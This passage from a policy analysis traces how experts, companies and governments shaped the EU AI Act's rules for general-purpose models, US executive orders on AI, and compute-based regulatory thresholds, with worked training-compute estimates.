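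Wang attributes the retreat to two young European companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The thesis uses process tracing, a method that reconstructs the steps between a suspected cause and an outcome and compares rival explanations. Wang asks why these companies succeeded where Google and OpenAI had failed, and tests three possible answers:

- **Access.** Aleph Alpha had at least 12 meetings with members of the German government between June and November 2023. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, held shares in Mistral and publicly criticized the rules. Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments directly on the Act.
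- **Message.** Both groups said that strict rules would damage European competitiveness, so this cannot explain the difference.
- **Credibility.** The European companies supplied less technical information than the American ones. But politicians saw them as the voice of European innovation and trusted them more.

The evidence for the first link, from the companies to their governments, is fairly good, a strong grade 3. The positions match, the meetings came before the change, and an investigation by the German group LobbyControl found that ministers had gone through Aleph Alpha's arguments one by one. However, France and Germany had their own reasons to protect a national AI industry and might have objected without any lobbying.

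The second link, from the governments to the final text, is weaker than the thesis suggests. The Act regulates foundation models directly, which Aleph Alpha opposed, and requires a summary of training data, even though Mistral's chief executive opposed disclosing that data. The deal looks more like what Microsoft had asked for in October. Negotiators were also under pressure to compromise because the Spanish presidency ended in December and Parliament faced elections the following June.

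The final Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every developer must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 floating-point operations, which, according to Wang, only GPT-4 met in December 2023.

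| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Developers of all foundation models reduce foreseeable risks | Only developers of models with systemic risk do so |
| Independent experts help to assess the risks | No requirement to involve outside experts |
| Training data must meet governance standards | No such standard for general-purpose models |
| Generative models need safeguards against illegal content | No equivalent duty |
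| Developers of generative models summarize copyrighted training data | Developers of all general-purpose models summarize their training content |
| No exemption for open-source foundation models | Open-source developers owe only the copyright policy and training summary, unless the model has systemic risk |

The biggest loss was the duty on all developers to reduce risks. The definition of systemic risk narrows the rules further, because it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* asks whether a known problem of smaller models would fall outside the definition even if it became systemic. Bias is an obvious example. The result was worse for the signatories of the April brief than for researchers concerned with catastrophic risk, because the strictest duties now apply to the models that most worry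 those researchers.

The deal also did not fully close the original gap. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues cite later work by Boine and Rolnick on a teacher who uses a language model to grade students. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would then become the provider of a high-risk system and have to do all the paperwork that involves.

### Where the terms came from

Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in an August 2021 report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the same month that others were telling the Commission about the gap. The term refers to a model trained on broad data, generally using "self-supervision at scale", that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. In self-supervision, a model learns from unlabeled data, for instance by predicting the next word. The term had reached the Brussels debate by May 2022, when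 the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) linked to the Stanford report.

Parliament adopted the term a year later, but the final Act uses only "general-purpose AI". EU officials largely popularized that phrase. According to *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, people seldom used it before the EU did. The final wording fits the Future of Life Institute's (2023) recommendation to treat foundation models as a kind of general-purpose AI, but this is weak evidence of influence because the Council had been using the broader term since 2021.

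The Act kept wording from Stanford's definition of a "foundation model" but not the term itself. Article 3 describes a general-purpose AI model as one that may be "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". The last four words are unusual enough to make this a strong grade 3 match. The article also requires that the model can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The OECD post had criticised the Council's definition for failing to separate general-purpose systems from others, and proposed defining them by their ability to accomplish "a range of distinct tasks". This is also a grade 3 match, but the phrase is more common.

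Scientists at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, also worked on the terms. The centre's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) says that the centre helped policymakers define general-purpose AI, foundation models and generative AI, and that its scientists stepped in at critical stages of the negotiations. This is a participant's account of its own role, so by itself it is grade 4.

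A paper from the center makes the claim more plausible. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues compared the terms in the Commission's, Council's and Parliament's texts before the final deal. They recommended defining foundation models by their general capabilities, measured by standardized evaluations. They also argued that if the definition of an AI system listed "content" among a system's outputs, it would not need to treat generative AI separately. The Act does define general-purpose models partly by what they can do, and its definition of an AI system includes content. Outside researchers may have supplied much of the vocabulary, but the center's scientists could advise the negotiators on it while the text could still change.

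### Expert warning or the shock of ChatGPT?

Uuk argues that experts had spotted the problem early and that ChatGPT only made it "politically impossible to ignore". Others put more weight on ChatGPT's arrival. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023, and Lenhart and colleagues say policymakers "suddenly faced" the task of fitting such tools into the Act.

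The drafts show that the Council had exempted general-purpose systems, reversed itself and agreed on the outline of its proposed duties for them before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot be the only reason the Act covers them. ChatGPT explains Parliament's position much better, since the negotiators who had set the subject aside in December 2022 were writing strict rules for it within months. The weakening of the rules in autumn 2023 is better explained by pressure from national governments, because public interest in AI was still very high at the time.

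The evidence that the experts' early warnings caused the Council's first rules is grade 4. The first official text after the August 2021 feedback did the opposite of what the experts wanted, and no drafter is known to have credited them with the French reversal. Government lawyers could also easily have found the gap themselves, because anyone trying to apply the proposal to GPT-3 would have noticed it. The later proposals probably mattered more. By the time Parliament needed rules in a hurry, researchers and campaigners had spent more than a year circulating definitions and arguments for regulating developers, much as Kingdon's account would predict.

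Neither explanation accounts for the two tiers. In their feedback, Clarke and colleagues had asked for rules on high-risk uses of general-purpose systems, but had not suggested a separate category for the most capable models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces that structure to the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives all online platforms basic duties and very large ones heavier duties. A developer's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk resembles a procedure in the EU's Digital Markets Act. Researchers helped persuade legislators that models needed rules, but the negotiators took much of the design from laws they already knew.

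## How did outside proposals enter US executive orders?

Outside experts got their proposals into US executive orders mainly by working in the White House or advising people who did. President Biden's 2023 order on AI drew on a document that academics had helped write while serving as officials. Parts of the order also closely match a RAND researcher's testimony. Most of the proposed duties were weaker in the order, largely because a president can use only the powers that Congress has granted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and has relied more on ideas from technology investors.

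### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who studies discrimination by algorithms, joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in May 2021 and stayed for 15 months. In October 2021, the office's deputy director, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, set out a plan for an AI bill of rights in an op-ed. Venkatasubramanian described what followed to Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The office met companies, campaigners and a group of high-school activists, held public sessions on subjects such as health and criminal justice, and asked for written comments on biometric technology. It also reviewed the text with agencies across the government, which took time because each had its own legal powers and concerns.

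The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) contains five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. People should know when a system affects them and why it reached its result, and they should be able to turn to a human who can fix mistakes. The document is non-binding and is not government policy, according to a disclaimer near the start.

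In *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Venkatasubramanian (2023) told senators that tools built by researchers, civil society groups and journalists had inspired the Blueprint. This is grade 2 evidence because he helped draft the Blueprint. However, he was crediting a whole field, including his own work in it, and he did not link any principle to a particular paper.

By the following autumn, supporters were crediting the Blueprint with wide influence on policy. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, listed nine federal and state measures in its flyer *Impacts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023). For *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024), Lage, Pruitt and Arnold searched the public records of 15 federal departments and found much less evidence of influence. Only five had mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve had done something that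 fit its principles, but several had begun such work earlier, and some were complying with executive orders from Trump's first term.

The flyer lists a joint statement by four federal agencies on enforcing discrimination law against automated systems. Lage and colleagues could not connect it to the Blueprint, and the flyer gives no evidence beyond the shared subject and the later date. Their method probably misses some influence, though, because, as they acknowledge, officials who follow advisory guidance have no reason to say so in their records.

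The clearest early borrowing was the Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination. It appeared "almost verbatim" in the White House's *Executive Order 14091* (2023) on racial equity, according to a Fast Company article quoted on the CCC Blog (2023). The Blueprint defines algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavor people because of their race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Because it includes "impacts", the definition covers systems that harm one group more than another even if nobody designed them to.

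When the White House began preparing a broader order on AI, members of Congress and civil rights groups wrote to ask that it include the Blueprint's principles, as The Conversation reported. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) included many of them, but only for the government's own use of AI. Section 10 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety. It described these practices as "derived from" the Blueprint and a risk framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so the evidence is grade 1. Agencies would have to consult the public, check for discrimination, tell people about the use of AI, and let them ask a human to reconsider a decision.

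OMB issued the rules in March 2024. Principles that had little effect as a white paper became requirements once a president ordered them, but they placed no new obligations on companies that sold hiring software to private employers.

### The six RAND recommendations

Section 4 of the order deals with safety and security. On September 19, 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott of RAND warned a Senate subcommittee that advanced AI could help a lone attacker cause a pandemic. He had worked at OSTP and the National Security Council before joining RAND. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) makes six recommendations, each of which can be compared with the order.

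| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in Section 4 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters, their location and their computing power; cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models | Close on reporting, partial on identity checks, nothing on securing clusters |
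| Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Developers above the same figure report what protection they have | Same threshold, weaker duty |
| Independent assessors review such models before and during training and before release | Developers report the results of their own safety tests | Weak |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbor for sharing safety problems | None | None |
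| Sellers of synthetic genes and gene-making machines check who their customers are | A federal framework encourages customer checks; federally funded researchers buy only from sellers that follow it | Close in aim, but binding only through funding |
| Sellers screen orders above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers screening, without a set length | Close in aim, but binding only through funding |

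The order weakened the third recommendation the most. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches and wanted developers to hold back unsafe models until they had fixed the problems. The order made developers disclose the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to find a system's flaws, but it gave no official the power to stop a release.

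Even the closest match between a proposal and the order is inexact. Alstott's example of a large cluster had more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order's initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second, which would have taken about 100,000 of the leading chips of 2023, at roughly 10^15 operations per second each.

The order also covered much that Alstott had not mentioned. Section 4 included work on labeling AI-generated content and on risks to critical infrastructure, a consultation on models whose weights anyone can download, and a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI.

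### Why the duties shrank

The order's legal basis explains much of the pattern. No statute let Biden license AI models, so the drafters had to rely on older laws passed for other purposes.

The Biden administration based the order's reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defense. The law also lets the government collect information from companies about their capacity to supply what the country needs. The order therefore presented reporting as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI. This power can support a requirement that companies describe their security measures, but it is a poor basis for requiring them to improve those measures. Opponents thought even the reporting duty stretched the law too far, and no court settled the question before Trump revoked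 the order.

The rules for cloud companies relied on emergency powers over foreign economic transactions, which Biden invoked against foreign hackers. This is presumably why the identity checks applied only to foreign customers, whereas Alstott had wanted them for everyone. The order relied on the government's control of its research grants for gene synthesis. A seller could ignore the framework, but scientists with federal grants would then have to buy elsewhere.

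Drafters may also have rejected some of the recommendations on their merits. The missing safe harbor is harder to explain by a lack of authority alone. Full protection from lawsuits would probably have needed Congress, but the president could at least have ordered an agency to set up a voluntary channel for sharing reports.

### The dispute over RAND's role

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key part in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described the report and RAND's response in a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico found that Alstott and other RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. A RAND spokesperson said the organization had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.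 Cruz also wrote that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped draft it.

Cruz went further than Politico and claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The texts do not support this. One recommendation has no counterpart in Section 4, and the order left out the independent review at the core of another. Cruz was a hostile reader making a broader case. In most of the letter, he accuses the Biden administration of censorship and describes AI safety standards as a way to control speech.

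All the accounts agree that RAND gave advice, but there is dispute about how much of its wording survived. The match between the texts is grade 3, and is strongest for the reporting of clusters and the 10^26 figure. RAND's reply adds an account from a participant, one with a reason to play down its role. If Politico's description of the drafts is right, RAND had a more direct route into the executive order than any outside group is known to have had into the EU's first draft of the AI Act. Confirming this would require the drafts themselves, or a White House official willing to say which passages came from RAND.

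RAND's proposals may not have reached the order through the testimony. The White House had announced in July 2023 that it was developing an order, and Alstott's September testimony built on earlier testimony by Matheny, so RAND could have given its advice before Alstott spoke. If so, the hearing matters mainly because it left a public record of what RAND wanted.

Many others were proposing similar measures. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators to license powerful models and require safety tests. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed registration and reporting for the most capable models. The same month, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models and protect them from theft. Identity checks for cloud customers dated back to an order Trump signed in January 2021, and the government had published guidance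 on screening synthetic genes in 2010. On those two subjects, resemblance to RAND's list is very weak evidence of RAND's influence.

Cruz also alleged that the order favored established AI companies. Matheny was a trustee of a body that oversees Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million to RAND in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. These ties justify examining RAND's advice, but they do not establish regulatory capture. The order's main reporting duties applied to models several times larger than any built so far, so they fell on the richest developers and not on their smaller rivals.

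### What outlived the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Three days later the White House issued Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. The reporting duty ended, and Commerce had not finished the permanent reporting rule it proposed in September 2024.

Other parts lasted longer because agencies had already carried them out. Axios' *AI+* (2024) wrote in December that the repeal might be "more of a rebrand", since much of the order would be in effect before Trump took office and most of it did not regulate companies.

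The rules for agencies' own use of AI partly support this. In April 2025 OMB replaced the 2024 guidance but kept the chief AI officers and a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. Agencies still have to test systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, and offer people a way to appeal. Some of the Blueprint's principles therefore still bind agencies under a president who rejected the document's purpose. The new guidance dropped the specific duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, which were the part closest to Venkatasubramanian's own research.

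The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up at NIST to do much of the testing work, also survived. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, according to Fortune (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered it underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. This suggests that model testing had gained supporters beyond the group that first proposed it.

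### The AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 also gave a small group of White House officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. One of them was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and a host of the *All-In* podcast, whom Trump had made special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *All-In* co-hosted the plan's launch in July, when Fortune (2025) described an agenda that had started on the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires and was becoming policy.

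The other host was the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of investors and politicians led by Jacob Helberg. In 2024 the Daily Herald reported that Helberg and his associates were drafting their own executive order. No published text links that draft to the Action Plan, so the evidence that it had any effect is grade 4. The evidence for Sacks's influence is much stronger because the order named his office as one of the plan's authors.

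The plan lists more than 90 federal actions, mostly to speed up data center construction, loosen regulation and promote exports of American AI. It also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. Dean Ball, who had studied AI policy at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, joined OSTP in 2025 and by his own account was the plan's main staff drafter. Venkatasubramanian had taken the same route four years earlier with very different ideas.

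The plan revived a few of the safety proposals. It called for CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. It also called for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic genes only from companies that screen both orders and customers, with enforcement in place of voluntary attestation. This went further than Biden's order and was closer to what Alstott had recommended. The evidence that RAND was the source is weak, because biosecurity experts had been asking for mandatory screening for years. But proposals about weapons and national security clearly survived the change of administration better than proposals about discrimination.

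### Executive Order 14365

Trump acted against state AI laws in December 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), on a "national policy framework" for AI, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. It directed the Commerce Department to list the laws that the department considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also called for a draft federal bill that would preempt, or override, state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

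The idea of stopping states from regulating AI came from free-market policy researchers as well as companies. In 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, proposed a "learning period" during which states could not regulate AI. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill in 2025, and a Senate version tied it to broadband funding. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A few months later, the executive order revived the aim and the link to broadband funding, which is grade 3 evidence that it drew on the failed moratorium. Thierer's influence is harder to establish, because technology companies and investors were demanding the same thing.

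Trump's order, like Biden's, was weaker than the proposal behind it. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order replaced the moratorium with lawsuits, funding conditions and a request to Congress. Some of Trump's allies opposed even these measures. The Daily Herald reported that, while officials were still working on the order, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, defended the states' right to make their own AI rules.

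### The 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity

In spring 2026 the administration came close to adopting a much stricter policy. Anthropic's model Mythos had raised fears about AI-assisted hacking, and officials were meeting AI companies to discuss it. Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, summarized press reports that the White House was considering an order that would require developers to get government testing and approval before releasing some models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that models might have to be proven safe "just like an FDA drug." Such an order would have been closer to Alstott's third recommendation than anything Biden had signed, but by then so many people had proposed some form of prior approval that the idea could not be traced to one person.

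*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported in May that Sacks, who had left his White House post, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played key roles in persuading Trump not to sign the order.

The narrower order that Trump did sign concerns AI and cybersecurity. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as mostly extending existing industry practice to more federal agencies, with little attempt to change what companies do. The Treasury runs a new clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats, though the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that the Treasury has the expertise. The center also notes that Commerce has claimed broad authority over access to AI models, even though the order only lets it advise on a classified testing process.

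A Tech Policy Press critique of the order points out that CAISI already had voluntary agreements with AI companies and was testing models before release. It argues that the White House should have created a robust public standard for such tests. Without one, outside researchers can contribute to federal testing through CAISI's technical work, but they have much less chance to see or challenge the classified part.

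## How did training compute become a legal threshold?

Researchers proposed regulating AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the "first living example" of such a threshold. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024 and California's SB 53 in 2025. The idea is easy to trace to published papers, but no official is known to have explained who chose the specific thresholds of 10^25 operations for Europe and 10^26 for the United States.

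### The case for counting operations

A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model is released has to identify it early, possibly before it exists. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for "frontier" models, defined as highly capable foundation models that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Its 24 authors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They admitted that the definition was too vague for a law, because nobody could reliably predict which models would have such abilities.

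In an appendix, they considered some substitutes. The simplest was to cover every foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computation, "for example, 10^26 FLOP" (floating-point operations), which they thought would cost roughly $100 million or more. A developer can work out how much compute it will use from its plans, and one that can pay for that much can probably also pay for compliance. They linked compute to danger through scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more compute make smaller errors on their training task. Such models usually do better on other tasks too.

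The paper also described two weaknesses of a compute threshold. Better algorithms would produce more capable models from the same number of operations, so the paper suggested lowering the threshold by formula as benchmark scores improved. A developer could also openly release a model just under the threshold, and someone else could then train it further until it exceeded the threshold. In the end, the paper did "not have a definite recommendation."

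Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) strengthened the earlier case by adding that a developer can't easily cut compute without making its model worse, and that a cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. They thought regulators should use compute only as an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a count of 45 million monthly users in the same way. The paper did not inspire the thresholds in the US order and the AI Act, since it justified them after both had been set.

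### Working out a model's compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

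- **70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens:** 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the EU threshold.
- **400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens:** 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU threshold but only about a third of the US one.

Both examples resemble real models from Meta. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training took 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for Llama 3 70B and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller model would have crossed the EU threshold if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

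Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of capacity in use. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two. That is accurate enough to tell 10^25 from 10^26, but it leaves doubt about models near a threshold. Doubling the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model would make it subject to the EU's strictest rules. Erben and colleagues therefore want developers to report both estimates.

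### Who chose the numbers?

| Law | Threshold | Main consequence | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers report training plans, security measures and test results | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk; developers notify the Commission, test models, reduce risks and report incidents | European Commission |
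| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, with the heaviest duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers publish a frontier AI framework | State legislature |

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that a training run would cost about $10 million at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and $104 million at the US threshold of 10^26. He assumed rented Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and added 50% for failed runs and other problems. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

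The best evidence for where the US number came from is still its match with the September 2023 testimony of RAND's Jeff Alstott. *Frontier AI Regulation* first appeared in July 2023, but its current text dates from November 7, eight days after Biden signed the order, so the figure in that text could have come from the order. The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Heim and Koessler infer that its drafters meant to cover future models, since by July 2024 no developer had officially reported training a model with that much compute.

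The origin of the EU number is even less well documented. Negotiators settled on 10^25 in the trilogue of late 2023, after Microsoft had suggested a threshold based on compute. The EU may have borrowed the idea of a compute threshold from the United States, but its number is ten times lower. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold should "single out the most advanced models", but not who proposed the number or why it is lower than the American one. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues could say only that legislators had "likely" set the number to match the best models of the time.

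California's source is clearer. SB 53 repeats the order's 10^26 threshold and its unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which makes this a strong grade 3 match. SB 53 also adds a revenue test that was not in the order. This test spares a start-up with one very large model from the heaviest duties, though that model could be as dangerous as a rich company's.

The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule from January 2025, also used 10^26 to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration dropped the framework that May.

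### Cheaper training

Developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, as an example. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula C = 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of Epoch AI's rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which DeepSeek-V3 matched on many tests.

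Computing also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every two years. A fixed threshold can therefore miss efficient models that are dangerous and cover small companies whose models are not dangerous.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the leading developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build better models, not to spend less on computing. Regulators can therefore still use compute to identify the most advanced models at any given time, as Erben and colleagues think they should. This is a good answer if the law is meant to give early warning of new abilities, but a poor one if it is meant to control a particular danger, because a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that abilities will spread to cheaper models, but they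 would rather deal with this through other rules than lower the threshold and regulate large numbers of old models.

### Computation after the main training run

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, a model's main training run. This excludes the compute used to improve a model afterward and the extra compute some models use each time they answer a question. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected data, usually added about 1 percent to the total, and many companies might fine-tune the same model. Heim and Koessler accepted that improvements after pre-training could be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, but doubted that they would let a model skip several generations.

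That advice soon became outdated. Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, whose performance depended heavily on computation used while answering. By 2025, Heim had co-authored a study with Erben and colleagues that recommended counting all computation that directly helps to adjust the finished model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They conceded that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. The AI Act was already closer to this broader approach, since one of its recitals includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total.

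Neither approach counts the computation a model uses to answer questions after release. Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working altogether if developers kept reusing old base models and improving them cheaply. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when spending on training was still growing fast.

### The weak link to harm

Sara Hooker, one of the 24 contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*, later questioned whether compute is much of an indicator of risk at all. Heim and Koessler thought her 2024 critique lacked nuance but accepted much of it. Compute predicts a model's errors in training, which predict its abilities, which predict its risk, but none of these predictions is reliable. Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" because the harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

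The problem can be large in biology, where specialized tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. This is presumably why Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for them. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a separate threshold made sense, because there was little evidence that scaling laws hold for such tools, and because so many groups could afford to train one that a threshold might be unworkable.

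CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a threshold based on one number departs from the AI Act's original, technologically neutral design. However, the Act lets developers contest the classification by showing that their model's capabilities do not create systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). It also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as its number of users.

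The "initial filter" defense fits the American order better than the European law. Biden's order mainly required reports, and a crude measure is good enough for deciding who must report. Under the AI Act, developers whose models cross the threshold must also reduce risks, unless they successfully contest the classification. Heim and Koessler hoped that the EU's Code of Practice would solve this by tying specific safeguards to test results.

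### How many models are above the line?

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It has identified another 22 that it believes fall below that level but cannot rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number is certainly higher now. Epoch counts each model only once, however many fine-tuned versions exist.

Many developers no longer publish enough information to calculate training compute directly. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision and ten as speculative. It estimated some of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models whose compute it knew. A regulator can demand the underlying figures, but outside researchers usually have to guess them when checking whether a developer should have notified the Commission.

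Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose figure is speculative. The list also supports Clark's prediction about the EU, since it includes two models from the French company Mistral and others from Saudi Arabia and China.

Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold vary widely. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' projections for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007, too wide for a regulator to plan its staffing.

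### Changing the number

LawAI, a legal research institute, told the experts advising California's governor that updating is "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" (*Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). It warned that a law that isn't updated may soon stop covering the systems legislators had in mind.

Biden's order made the threshold the easiest to change. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, so the 10^26 threshold applied only until the department set different conditions. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

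Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Parliament and the Council can block such an act but cannot rewrite it. Heim and Koessler argue that the Act already implies a moving threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models without specifying a date. But the Act sets no deadline for an update, and the Commission decides when one is necessary.

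The Joint Research Centre recruited 15 outside experts in September 2024 to advise on these rules. The Centre says their work informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for developers, and it published six of their reports that October. In their report, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. The higher threshold would let officials concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and ignore older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

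The paper also considers an automatic rule, such as setting the threshold at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that run was Grok-3's, which would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But developers could not plan around a number that moved without notice, and leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. The paper leans toward continuous assessment by a permanent body with its own technical staff.

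Two of the other reports cover measures besides compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a method that combines scores from many benchmarks into a simpler measure of capability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* would consider how widely people use a model, since biased output does more damage when a model has millions of users. Neither measure can fully replace compute as an early filter, because officials cannot test a model or count its users before it exists.

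Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. By Epoch's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would exempt both listed Mistral models from the strictest duties. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a procedure for rebutting the classification. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will be hard to tell how much the experts' advice mattered, because two powerful governments had asked for the same thing before the reports came out.

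The Commission had planned to brief member states in September 2025 on an update to the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission's online text of Article 51 still gives the threshold as 10^25.

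## How did California turn a vetoed safety bill and an expert report into law?

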